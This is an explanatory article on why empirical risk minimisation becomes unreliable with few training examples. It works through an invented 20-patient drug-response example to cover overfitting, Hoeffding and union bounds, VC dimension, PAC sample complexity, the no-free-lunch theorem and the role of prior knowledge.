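# Why empirical risk minimisation becomes unreliable when training data is scarce, and how prior knowledge compensates

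## What does a learner do when it minimises empirical risk?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle of choosing, from a fixed set of candidate prediction rules, the rule with the smallest average error on a collection of examples with known answers. It can produce a spam filter, a regression line through laboratory measurements or a neural network that sorts photographs. Van der Laan's *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) calls ERM "a central tool in modern statistics and machine learning". The principle is well justified when examples are plentiful, but when they are scarce, the best-fitting rule often predicts new cases badly, and the learner needs information from another source.

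In an invented example, a clinic has given a new drug to 20 patients and recorded whether each of them responded. It has also recorded 20 yes/no features of each patient, such as whether the patient smokes, carries a certain gene variant or has high blood pressure. The clinic wants a rule that uses these features to predict whether the drug will work for the next patient.

### Examples, loss and risk

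Each patient in the records is a labelled example (x, y), where x is the patient's features and y is the label, here "responded" or "did not respond". The number of training examples is n, so the clinic has n = 20. A rule, or hypothesis, is a function h that turns any x into a prediction h(x).

A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest one for classification, the 0–1 loss, is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The choice of loss determines what counts as a good rule. Under the 0–1 loss, for example, overlooking a patient who would have responded to treatment adds the same loss as treating one who would not.

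The theory also assumes that the training examples and future cases are all drawn independently from a single probability distribution, which does not change and which the learner does not know. For the clinic, this means that past and future patients arrive like random picks from one large population. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), von Luxburg and Schölkopf give one case where the assumption is safe and another where it fails badly. A large collection of digits handwritten by many different people is close to an independent sample of all handwritten digits. In drug discovery, however, laboratory tests are so expensive that chemists label few compounds, and they choose those few carefully, so the labelled compounds do not represent compounds in general. Training data can therefore easily be both scarce and hand-picked. The clinic would have the same problem if its doctors had tried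 the drug only on patients they expected to benefit.

The theory assumes little else. The source may be any distribution, and the labels may be partly random, so two patients with identical features may respond differently.

With a loss and a source in place, the quality of a rule is its expected risk:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

The expected risk is the average loss of h over all the cases the source could produce. Under the 0–1 loss it is simply the probability that h is wrong about a new patient. This is the number the clinic cares about, and nobody can compute it without knowing the source. What the clinic can compute is the empirical risk:

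Rₙ(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

The empirical risk is the average loss of h on the n training examples. In classification it is also called the training error. In the clinic example, it is the share of the 20 patients whose response the rule predicts wrongly.

The last ingredient is the hypothesis space H, the set of candidate rules from which the learner chooses. ERM then amounts to one line:

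hₙ = the rule h in H with the smallest Rₙ(h)

The learner scores every candidate on the training examples and keeps the one with the lowest score, the empirical risk minimiser.

That line does not specify which rules belong to H or how to choose between rules that share the lowest score, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026), a philosophical study of learning theory. In a neural network, H is the set of all functions that the network can compute under some setting of its connection weights. The training procedure breaks the tie. It is usually a form of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Both choices are forms of inductive bias, which is any restriction or preference that makes a learner choose one rule over another that fits the data equally well.

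### Three hypothesis spaces for the clinic

The clinic could start with a very small space of 40 rules. Each rule uses a single feature and predicts a response either when the feature is present or when it is absent. For example, one rule predicts that the drug works for patients who carry the gene variant, and another predicts that it works for patients who do not.

The space of "and" rules is far larger. Each rule requires some features to be present, requires others to be absent and ignores the rest. For example, one rule predicts a response for patients who carry the gene variant, have high blood pressure and do not smoke. Each of the 20 features can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion.

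Finally, the clinic could allow every yes/no function of the features. Each function can be written as a table that lists every possible combination of the 20 answers, with "responds" or "does not respond" beside each. Any way of filling in the table counts as a rule, however erratic it looks.

Each of these spaces contains the one before it, since a one-feature rule is an "and" rule that ignores the other 19 features. A larger space can express rules that a smaller one cannot. For example, if the drug works for patients with either of two gene variants, no "and" rule captures this exactly, because the condition is an "or". The space of all functions contains the right rule, along with a vast number of wrong ones.

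### Why the principle works when data is plentiful

People fitted rules to data long before anyone had a theory of ERM. The classical statistical methods of least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it, as Vladimir Vapnik notes in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis explained when the practice is justified. Learning machines were a popular subject at Moscow's Institute of Automation and Remote Control in the 1960s, according to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013), and the pair's first paper on the question, published in 1968, already presented its result as necessary for designing learning algorithms. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971) gives the fuller version. It starts from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the frequency of an event over many independent trials approaches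 the event's probability. "This rule is wrong about the patient" is such an event, so the training error of any one rule, fixed in advance, approaches its expected risk as the sample grows. But a learner compares many rules on the same sample and keeps the one with the lowest error, so it needs the training errors of all the rules to be close to their expected risks at the same time. Vapnik and Chervonenkis observed that this uniform convergence can fail even in very simple cases, and worked out conditions under which it holds.

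When every rule in H has a training error close to its expected risk, ERM chooses a rule nearly as good as the best in H. Suppose the sample is large enough that each rule's training error is within 2 percentage points of its expected risk, and that the best rule has an expected risk of 10%. The best rule's training error is then at most 12%. The empirical risk minimiser has the lowest training error in H, so its training error is also at most 12%, and its expected risk is at most 14%. Its expected risk therefore exceeds that of the best rule by no more than 4 points, twice the 2-point margin. As the sample grows, the margin shrinks towards zero, and so does this gap.

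How large a sample has to be depends on H. Vapnik considers the ratio of the number of examples to the capacity of H, which he measures by its VC dimension (the largest number of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way). A low training error is good evidence of a low error on new cases when this ratio is large, but when it is small, even a rule with zero training error may still have a high error on new cases.

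### Approximation error and estimation error

A rule can do badly on new cases because H contains no good rule, or because H contains one and the learner picked a worse one. Separating these causes requires comparing the learner's rule with f∗, the best rule of any kind, whether or not it is in H. Even f∗ usually makes mistakes. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule based on height alone is wrong about at least 40% of them. No learner can remove this part of the error, so the comparison includes only the error above that of f∗.

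Write h∗ for the best rule in H, the one with the smallest expected risk. Then

R(hₙ) − R(f∗) = [R(h∗) − R(f∗)] + [R(hₙ) − R(h∗)]

The first bracket is the approximation error: how much worse the best rule in H is than the best rule of any kind. The second is the estimation error: how much worse the chosen rule is than the best rule in H. (Usage varies a little. Sterkenburg and colleagues count the unavoidable mistakes of f∗ as part of the approximation error, and many authors average both terms over the random draw of the training set.)

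If the clinic shrinks its hypothesis space from all functions to the "and" rules, the approximation error either stays the same or rises, because the best rule in a subset cannot beat the best rule in the whole set. The error was zero for the space of all functions, which contains f∗. If the truth is an "or", the error is now above zero, and recruiting more patients will not reduce it, because the approximation error does not depend on the sample.

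The estimation error tends to go the other way. ERM selects for low training error, and any rule's training error may, by chance, be well below its expected risk. Fewer rules in H mean fewer chances for ERM to select a bad rule that happened to fit the sample well. If H contains only one rule, the data cannot affect the choice, so the estimation error is zero for every possible sample, and any error the rule makes is approximation error or unavoidable. Shrinking H can also raise the estimation error, because removing an excellent rule that the learner would have found anyway can leave it choosing at random among mediocre ones.

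Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, add a third term, the optimisation error, which arises when the search stops before it reaches the true minimum of the empirical risk. It matters most when learning is limited by computing time rather than by the number of examples. They call a problem "small-scale" when the number of examples is the limit, because the learner can then keep computing until the optimisation error is negligible. A clinic with 20 patients has a small-scale problem, so two terms are enough, at least if the learner can search its space thoroughly.

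Theorems bound the estimation error using the capacity of H and the size of the sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that assessing the approximation error remains informal, because it depends on knowledge of the subject. A statistician can tell the clinic roughly how many patients a given space of rules requires, but the clinic needs a pharmacologist to judge whether that space contains a good rule.

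### Overfitting and prior knowledge

A large estimation error usually goes with overfitting, where a rule fits accidents of the training sample and so predicts new cases worse than training cases. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate this with a physics experiment that measures the force needed to drag objects of different weights over a rough surface. The measurements lie almost on a straight line. A wiggly curve passes through every point and has an empirical risk of zero, while the straight line misses most points by a little. A physicist would choose the line and attribute the misses to measurement error. If that is right, the curve has overfitted by following those errors. Underfitting is the opposite fault, and it occurs when the rules in H are too simple to follow a real pattern.

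The measurements alone do not rule out the curve. If the true relation did wiggle, the straight line would have the high expected risk. The physicist's confidence comes from experience of how friction behaves and how instruments err. Such information is called prior knowledge, which is anything the learner is given about the task other than its labelled training examples. It may be a scientist's opinion, a known symmetry of the problem, unlabelled records or a model trained on other data.

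Every learner has an inductive bias, since it must choose somehow among rules that fit the data equally well, but only some of these biases are based on prior knowledge. If the clinic considers only the 40 one-feature rules because a pharmacologist has reason to think that a single gene governs the response, its bias is based on prior knowledge. The clinic would have the same bias without that support if it chose those rules because 40 are easy to check by hand.

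### The diagnosis for few-shot learning

Few-shot learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with tasks for which only a handful of labelled examples exist. Its standard form is "N-way K-shot" classification, in which the learner gets K examples of each of N classes, so a 5-way 1-shot task has one example of each of five classes. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao, Kwok and Ni, 2020) surveys the many methods proposed for few-shot learning and identifies their common difficulty as the unreliability of the empirical risk minimiser, which it calls the core issue of supervised few-shot learning. With few examples, the empirical risk may be far from the expected risk, so the rule that minimises the empirical risk may not come close to minimising the expected risk, and the learner overfits.

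The survey argues this by applying the error decomposition to small samples, and it offers no new theorem. It is useful because it organises a scattered literature. Total error depends on the examples, the hypothesis space and the way the learner searches that space. Prior knowledge can help with any of the three, and Wang and colleagues sort existing methods by which one it helps. In one of their examples, which is close to the clinic's case, a laboratory wants to predict whether a new molecule is toxic. It has only a few test results for that molecule but has results for many similar ones, which serve as prior knowledge. *From Few-Shot Learning to Data-Efficient Intelligence* (Wang, 2026), by the survey's first author, also starts from the failure of ERM on sparse data. It extends the problem to language models that learn a task from examples in their input and to software agents that must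 adapt to a user after a few interactions.

A sample that is too small for one hypothesis space may be ample for another, so a learner with little data can reduce estimation error by choosing a smaller space. Wang and colleagues argue against choosing a space only for its simplicity. Real problems tend to be complicated, so a small space of simple rules often contains no good rule, and the learner has then exchanged estimation error for approximation error. They want a space that is small because prior knowledge has excluded the rules unlikely to be right. The clinic can cut 3.5 billion rules to 40, but the cut helps only if one of the 40 comes close to describing who responds to the drug.

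## Why does a close fit to a few examples say so little about new ones?

Suppose a pharmacologist chooses one rule before anyone opens the clinic's records: the drug works for patients who carry the gene variant. The rule is wrong about each of the 20 patients with probability R(h), so its training error averages R(h) over all the samples of 20 that the clinic might have drawn. The training error of a rule fixed in advance is therefore an unbiased but rough estimate of its expected risk. If the rule is wrong about half of all patients, its training error has a standard deviation of √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points, but is too high as often as too low.

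That balance disappears if the clinic scores every rule in H and keeps hₙ, the one with the lowest training error. In every sample, hₙ fits at least as well as h∗, the best rule in H, so its training error is on average no higher than R(h∗). Its expected risk is never lower than R(h∗), because no rule in H has a lower one. Writing E for the average over possible samples,

E[Rₙ(hₙ)] ≤ R(h∗) ≤ E[R(hₙ)]

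A rule's training error depends partly on how good the rule is and partly on how well it happens to fit these 20 patients. Choosing the rule with the lowest training error favours rules that fit these patients by chance, and that chance fit does not carry over to new patients. The chosen rule's training error is therefore a downward-biased estimate of its error on new patients.

The same effect occurs wherever people pick the best of several noisy scores. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) connects it to over-fitting in model selection and to the winner's curse in auctions, which it attributes to evaluators who don't adjust for how the winner was selected. It also reports that six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3%, four times their share of all schools. Small schools are overrepresented at the top because their averages depend on few pupils and so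 vary more by chance.

### Good scores from pure noise

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when the features carry no information about the response. If each patient's response and 20 features are all independent coin flips, every rule has an expected risk of 50%.

For a single rule fixed in advance, the number of patients it gets right follows the binomial distribution. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and C(20, k) of them contain exactly k right answers. The number of patterns with at least 15 right is

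15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700

so the rule gets at least 15 of 20 patients right with probability 21,700/1,048,576, about 2.07%.

The clinic's 40 one-feature rules come in opposite pairs. If "responds when the feature is present" gets only 5 patients right, "responds when the feature is absent" gets the other 15. Each feature therefore supplies a rule with at least 15 right with probability 4.14%, twice the figure for one rule. The probability that at least one of the 20 features does so is

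1 − (1 − 0.0414)²⁰ ≈ 0.57

A clinic that tests 40 rules on worthless data has a 57% chance of finding one that is right about at least three-quarters of its patients. On average, the best of the 40 has a training error of 26%, but its expected error on new patients is 50%.

More features make this worse. With 1,000 of them, the clinic has about a 92% chance of finding a rule that gets at least 17 patients right. Only 1,351 of the 1,048,576 patterns are that good, but each feature can predict in either direction, so it succeeds with probability 0.258%, and 1 − (1 − 0.00258)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 92%. Adding patients makes a close fit by chance less likely. With 200 patients and the original 20 features, the chance that any rule reaches 75% correct is about one in 60 billion. The best rule still looks better than it is, but it typically gets only about 115 of the 200 right, or 57.5%.

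Medical researchers met this problem with microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) reports a simulation close to the clinic's case. Each simulated data set had 20 profiles of 6,000 random numbers, all drawn from the same distribution, with ten profiles arbitrarily labelled "Class 1" and ten "Class 2". The procedure selected the genes that differed most between the classes and combined them into a predictor. In 98.2% of the data sets, the predictor classified all 20 profiles correctly, and in the rest it made one mistake. Because the labels were arbitrary, it could do no better than guessing on new profiles.

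Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect on real gene data. They took 62 colon and 102 prostate tissue samples, some cancerous and some normal, and shuffled the labels so that the genes carried no information about them. They then ran 124 variants of ten standard classification methods and recorded the lowest error. They tested each variant on samples left out of its training, so the bias came from picking the best of 124 results. Over 20 shuffles, the median lowest error was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data. The prostate result is clearer evidence because the two classes are almost equal in size, so no method should beat 49% except by luck. In the colon data, always guessing "tumour" already gives an error of 35%.

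They then restored the true labels and cut both data sets to as little as 60% of their size. Each variant tended to do worse with less data, but the lowest of the 124 errors stayed at about 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate. The smaller samples also made the 124 estimates more scattered, which lowered the minimum and roughly offset the general rise in error. Someone who saw only the best result would not have noticed that there was less data.

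### A margin that covers every rule at once

The coin-flip calculation relies on knowing that every rule is worthless. A general guarantee must hold for any data source, and the standard one combines two inequalities.

Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded the probability that a sum of independent random quantities strays far from its expected value. The bound needs only the range in which each quantity lies, so it applies even when the learner knows nothing else about the source. For a rule fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, it gives

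P(|Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The probability of a miss of at least ε falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. For 20 patients and a miss of at least 25 points, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 16%, while the exact probability for a coin-flip rule is 4.1%. The bound is looser because it holds for every source. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995.

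The union bound extends this to the whole hypothesis space, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with a large circle in which every point represents a possible training sample. Each bad rule has an oval of "misleading" samples, on which it looks good. ERM can go wrong only if the actual sample falls inside one of the ovals, and their combined area is at most the sum of their individual areas. The ovals shrink as the number of examples grows, but adding rules to the hypothesis space adds more ovals.

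Adding up Hoeffding's bound over all |H| rules in a finite space gives

P(some h in H has |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2nε²)

Let δ be the risk of failure the learner will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(2/δ), so

ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H has a training error within this margin of its expected risk. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margins for the clinic are:

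| Patients | One rule fixed in advance | 40 one-feature rules | 3²⁰ "and" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

If the best of the 40 one-feature rules has a training error of 25% on 20 patients, its expected risk could be as high as 68%, so the guarantee does not exclude a worthless rule. An "and" rule that fits all 20 patients could still misclassify 80% of new ones. If it fit 2,000 patients without error, its expected risk would be at most 8%.

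Franc (2026) points out in the university lecture *Empirical Risk Minimization* that the guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, because it covers every rule in H however the learner picks one. But H must be fixed before the learner sees the data. If a clinic tries the one-feature rules, dislikes the result and moves on to "and" rules, it has been choosing from the larger space all along, even if it finally reports a one-feature rule.

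There are 87 million times as many "and" rules as one-feature rules, yet with 20 patients their margin is not quite twice as large. This is because the bound multiplies |H| by a probability that shrinks exponentially with nε². Making the space 100 times larger multiplies the bound by 100, but adding ln 100, about 4.6, to 2nε² cancels this, whatever the size of the original space. Van der Laan describes the same effect for K estimators, where a guarantee that covers all of them together typically needs only an extra log K term.

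The union bound is often pessimistic because it adds up each rule's chance of a misleading fit as if no two rules could mislead on the same sample. Similar rules tend to mislead on the same samples, so a thousand near-copies of one rule add far less risk than a thousand unrelated rules. Boulesteix and Strobl's results fit this. Most of the bias they found came from choosing among the ten methods, and choosing among each method's many settings added only a moderate amount. Overlap matters most for infinite hypothesis spaces, where ln|H| is infinite and this margin is useless without a better way of counting rules.

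### The memorising rule

Even with the logarithm, the margin is too large to be useful for the clinic's largest space, which contains every yes/no function of the 20 features. The features have 2²⁰ possible combinations and each can receive either prediction, so the space has 2 to the power 1,048,576 rules. The logarithm of that number is about 727,000. With 20 patients, the margin is about 135, but error rates can differ by at most 1.

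This space contains a rule that memorises the records. It predicts the recorded outcome for any new patient whose 20 answers match those of a recorded patient, and "does not respond" for everyone else. If no two recorded patients have the same answers but different outcomes, the rule has zero training error, so ERM may select it. Yet its predictions for patients whose answers don't match any record are the same whatever outcomes were recorded. Twenty patients determine the outcome for at most 20 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. Of the functions that fit the records perfectly, exactly half predict a response for any given combination outside the records, and the other half predict none.

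Franc gives an example in which 80% of cases are positive and the single feature, a number on a continuous scale, carries no information about the label. The best rule always predicts "positive" and is wrong 20% of the time. A rule that memorises the training cases and predicts "negative" for every unseen case has no training error but an expected risk of 80%. The hypothesis space contains the best rule, so the approximation error is zero and the estimation error is 60 percentage points. Collecting more data does not help, because a new case almost never repeats an old value exactly. In the clinic's finite table, more patients would slowly fill in the missing entries, but there are over a million entries to fill.

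Ordinary families of functions can contain a memorising rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include an exercise in showing that a polynomial can act as one if it predicts "yes" wherever its value is at least zero. Polynomials also show how predictions can worsen as the training fit improves. In Sutherland's course notes *Statistical Learning Theory* (2025), ERM fits polynomials of rising degree to a few noisy points around a cubic curve. The cubic fit has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on new ones. At degree 9, the training error falls to 0.07, but the error on new points rises to 3.08. At degree 14, the training error rounds to zero and the error on new points is 778,473. Some very large models fit their training data exactly and still predict well, so a training error of zero does not by itself show whether a model will predict new points well or badly.

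### Another sample, another rule

In the coin-flip example, the clinic overrates its rule but loses nothing by choosing it, because every other rule is equally worthless. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing treatments from randomised experiments, distinguishes the winner's curse, which is the difference between the selected treatment's estimated and true effects, from regret, which is what the experimenter loses by not using the truly best treatment. Regret corresponds to the estimation error, and it appears once H contains a rule that is better than the others.

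Suppose the gene variant does predict the response and is right for 70% of patients, while the other 19 features remain coin flips, so the clinic should choose the gene rule. With 20 patients, a binomial calculation gives a 52% chance that some worthless rule fits better than the gene rule, and a 17% chance that one ties with it. The gene rule is the only best-fitting rule in just 31% of samples. If two clinics each ran the study on their own 20 patients, both would choose the gene rule less than a quarter of the time. With 200 patients each, a worthless rule would match or beat the gene rule in fewer than one sample in 1,000.

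This instability is a second sign of fitting too few examples, but a clinic with only one sample may never notice it. The clinic has one rule with one training error, and it can't tell from its records that 20 other patients would have led to a different rule. Two rules based on different coin-flip features disagree on about half of new patients, so whether a patient gets the drug may depend on who happened to enrol in the study.

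Gene studies show the same instability. Simon notes that leaving out a single sample and repeating the whole procedure will generally change the set of selected genes. *Evaluation of gene importance in microarray data based upon probability of selection* reports that the same selection algorithm can choose different genes from different subsets of the data, but that biologically significant genes tend to reappear. Its method uses that repetition to decide which genes to keep. In the example above, the gene rule would also be chosen more often than any one of the worthless rules, but the clinic would have little chance of discovering this from a single sample of 20.

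Instability also affects models that estimate each patient's risk as a percentage. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking how much an individual's predicted risk would vary if researchers rebuilt the model on other samples of the same size. This variation matters most for patients near the threshold at which doctors start treatment, because a different sample could move them across it. The sample can even change the choice between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one.

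*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026), a case study from a coronary care unit, argues that when a study records few medical events, stability may matter more than separating high-risk from low-risk patients as well as possible. It recommends choosing the variables in advance and avoiding data-driven optimisation. Under this approach, the clinic would test only the pharmacologist's gene rule. Every sample would then give the same rule, and the margin for 20 patients would be 0.30 instead of 0.43. That is still too wide to show that a rule with a training error of 25% beats a coin flip, so confirming even a well-chosen rule would require more patients.

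## How many examples does a hypothesis space of a given size need?

The calculation is simplest when some rule in H predicts every patient's response correctly, which learning theorists call the realisable case. That rule fits any set of records, so ERM always finds a rule with zero training error. ERM goes wrong only if a bad rule also happens to fit the records and the clinic picks that one.

Call a rule bad if its expected risk is above ε. A bad rule is right about a random patient with probability below 1 − ε, so it is right about all n patients with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any bad rule fits all n patients is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

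n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the clinic wants to be 95% sure (δ = 0.05) of getting a rule that is wrong about at most 10% of new patients (ε = 0.1). It needs 67 patients for the 40 one-feature rules, 250 for the "and" rules, and about 7.3 million for the space of all yes/no functions, although 20 features can describe only 1,048,576 different patients. If every combination of features were equally common, a clinic with 7.3 million records would already have seen 99.9% of the combinations, so it would be looking up almost every answer rather than predicting it.

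A guarantee of this form is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The sample complexity of H is the smallest number of examples with which some learner can meet the guarantee for every possible source, and the formula gives an upper limit on it. This limit rises much faster as ε shrinks than as δ shrinks. With the 40 rules, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 39 more patients, while halving ε doubles the total.

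The derivation only requires that the chosen rule fit every example. The existence of a perfect rule guarantees that there is such a rule to choose. An "and" rule that fits 2,000 patients without error therefore has an expected risk of at most 1.25%, much lower than the 8% bound from Hoeffding's inequality.

### When no rule is perfect

If even the best rule in H makes mistakes, the clinic can no longer discard a rule for making one. It has to compare error rates, and its goal becomes a rule within ε of the best in H. ERM comes within twice the Hoeffding margin of the best rule, so setting that margin to ε/2 gives

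n ≥ 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

For the same ε and δ as before, the requirements are:

| Hypothesis space | Some rule in H is perfect | No rule in H is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 one-feature rules | 67 | 1,476 |
| 3²⁰ "and" rules | 250 | 5,133 |
| All yes/no functions | 7.3 million | 145 million |

The difference comes from the ε² in the denominator. When a perfect rule exists, a single mistake eliminates a rule, and a rule with a 10% error rate makes its first mistake after about 10 patients on average. Without a perfect rule, the clinic may have to tell a 20% error rate from a 30% one by counting mistakes. The observed rates fluctuate by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so halving the gap between two rates quadruples the number of patients needed to tell them apart.

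### Counting labellings instead of rules

These formulas don't help when the hypothesis space is infinite. Suppose the clinic plots its 20 patients as points on a plane, with age on one axis and blood pressure on the other. Each rule splits the plane with a straight line and predicts a response on one side. There are infinitely many such lines, but many of them divide the patients in the same way. If no three points lie on a line, the rules can label the 20 points in only 382 of the 1,048,576 possible ways. Two rules that agree on every patient fit the data equally well, so what matters is the number of labellings, not the number of rules.

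A hypothesis space shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way. Lines shatter the three corners of a triangle, because a line can cut off any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. No set of four points works:

- If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three.
- If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, no line can put one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other.
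- If three points lie in a row, no line can separate the middle one from the two at the ends.

The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H can shatter. H needs to shatter only one set of that size. For lines in the plane, d = 3.

The clinic's one-feature rules have a VC dimension of 5, since shattering six patients would take 64 rules. The "and" rules have a VC dimension of 20. They can shatter a set of 20 patients who each lack exactly one of the 20 features, a different one for each patient, because a rule can exclude any group of them, and no one else in the set, by requiring the features that group lacks. Some "and" rule therefore fits these 20 patients perfectly whatever their responses were, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that the rule works. The space of all functions shatters all 1,048,576 combinations in the table.

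The VC dimension often grows with the number of adjustable parameters in a rule, but the two can differ greatly. In a textbook example, each rule predicts "yes" wherever sin(ax) is positive. Each rule has only one adjustable parameter, a, but the hypothesis space has an infinite VC dimension.

By Sauer's lemma, if d is finite and n exceeds d, the rules can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways, where e ≈ 2.718. This bound grows as a power of n, while the number of all possible labellings, 2ⁿ, grows exponentially. Vapnik and Chervonenkis applied the union bound to labellings by imagining a second sample of the same size and counting the labellings of both samples together. In the resulting bounds, a term of about d·ln(n/d) replaces ln|H|.

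This leads to the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For binary classification, the following statements are equivalent:

- H has a finite VC dimension.
- The training errors of all rules in H converge uniformly to their expected risks, at a rate that does not depend on the source.
- ERM learns H, meaning that for every ε and δ some finite number of examples is enough, whatever the source.
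- Some learner learns H.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) credits the link between finite d and finite sample complexity to work by Vapnik and others in the 1980s. The equivalence can fail outside classification. Every empirical risk minimiser can fail even on some convex problems that another learner solves.

The VC dimension also largely determines how many examples a learner needs. Up to constant factors, the best learner needs (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case when some rule in H is perfect, and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² when none is.

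The slower rate can appear even when labels are not random. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study problems in which a fixed function determines every label but need not belong to H. Their example is a medical scan detailed enough to determine whether an abnormality is present, by a rule too complicated for H to contain. The rate depends on the diameter K of the space, the largest number of points on which two of its rules disagree. If K is infinite, as it is for lines, the number of examples still grows at least as 1/ε². If K is finite, it grows as 1/ε, and for a fixed d the new result reduces the dependence on K from K to its cube root, apart from logarithmic factors. Their learner combines ERM with memorisation. Because each case has a fixed label, the learner can reuse the labels it has already seen,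 so only unseen cases can cause errors.

### No learner succeeds on every problem

The clinic might hope for a learner that needs no restriction on H and works for any drug. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out. Wu (2019), in the lecture notes *Bias-Complexity Tradeoff*, states it for binary classification over a set X of possible cases. For any learner and any n below |X|/2, there is a source such that

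1. some function f has an expected risk of zero, and
2. with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the n training examples, the learner's rule has an expected risk of at least 1/8.

For the clinic, |X| is 1,048,576, so the theorem applies to any learner with up to 524,287 patients.

To prove it, we take 2n equally likely cases and consider all 2^(2n) ways of labelling them. The learner sees n examples, so at least half of the cases remain unseen. As in the clinic's table, the labellings that agree with the sample split evenly on every unseen case, so any prediction for it is wrong under half of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner mislabels half of the unseen cases, so its expected risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Its average risk must therefore be at least 1/4 under at least one labelling, which we take as f. Because risk lies between 0 and 1, the learner's risk under f must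 be at least 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7, or its average would be below 1/4.

These figures are modest because the learner has seen almost half of the domain. With 20 patients and all 1,048,576 combinations equally common, the same averaging gives an expected risk above 49.999%, almost that of a coin flip.

The theorem rules out a single learner that succeeds on every such f, but it does not make any particular f hard to learn. As Wu points out, ERM succeeds on the same problem if its hypothesis space is small and contains f. If f is one of 40 rules, 46 patients are enough to ensure that the probability of the expected risk exceeding 1/8 is less than 1/7. The theorem also proves one direction of the fundamental theorem. If d is infinite, H shatters sets of every size, so the same argument applies to functions in H, and no sample is large enough for all of them.

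A common objection is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. The proof gives every labelling the same weight, and nearly all labellings are patternless. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the yes/no functions of 20 features has a description more than ten bits shorter than its full table of 1,048,576 entries. In drug responses, by contrast, two patients who differ in a single feature usually respond alike, and many features make no difference. If all functions were equally likely, records of past patients would be useless for predicting how new ones will respond, and doctors could not have learned anything from them.

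The objection holds against one popular reading of the theorem, that all learners are equally good in practice, but not against the theorem itself, which requires only one function per learner on which that learner does badly. Nor does the objection remove the need for an inductive bias. "Real problems have patterns" is a claim about the source that goes beyond the labelled examples, and it is too vague to be a basis for choosing between two rules that both have a pattern. To benefit from the unevenness, a learner has to favour the kinds of function that occur, either by leaving others out of H or by giving them less weight.

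### Does ERM make the best use of its examples?

In binary classification, ERM's weakness as a method explains at most a small part of why it needs so many examples. When H contains a perfect rule, ERM needs at most about (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor. Hanneke gives two older lower bounds for small ε and δ: every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples on some source, and at least ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) on some source. Constant factors aside, the bound for ERM exceeds what every learner needs by at most a factor of ln(1/ε), which is 2.3 at an error of 10% and 4.6 at 1%.

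For some spaces the logarithm is necessary, as a small example shows. Suppose a drug works for every genetic type of patient except one. H contains 101 rules, each with a different type as the exception, so d = 1. The true exception is a type that never turns up at the clinic, and the other 100 types are equally common. ERM must choose a rule in H, and if that rule's exception is one of the common types, it gives the wrong answer for 1% of patients. ERM can rule out a type only when the data include a patient of that type. If it chooses at random among the types missing from the data, it needs nearly 700 patients to choose the true exception 95% of the time. If it always chooses a common type when one is still missing, it needs about 750.

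A learner that may go outside H can predict a response for every type that it has not seen fail. It reaches a 1% error with 95% confidence after 299 patients, regardless of which type is the exception or how common each type is. Learning theorists call a learner "proper" if it must output a rule in H, as ERM must by definition, and "improper" if it need not.

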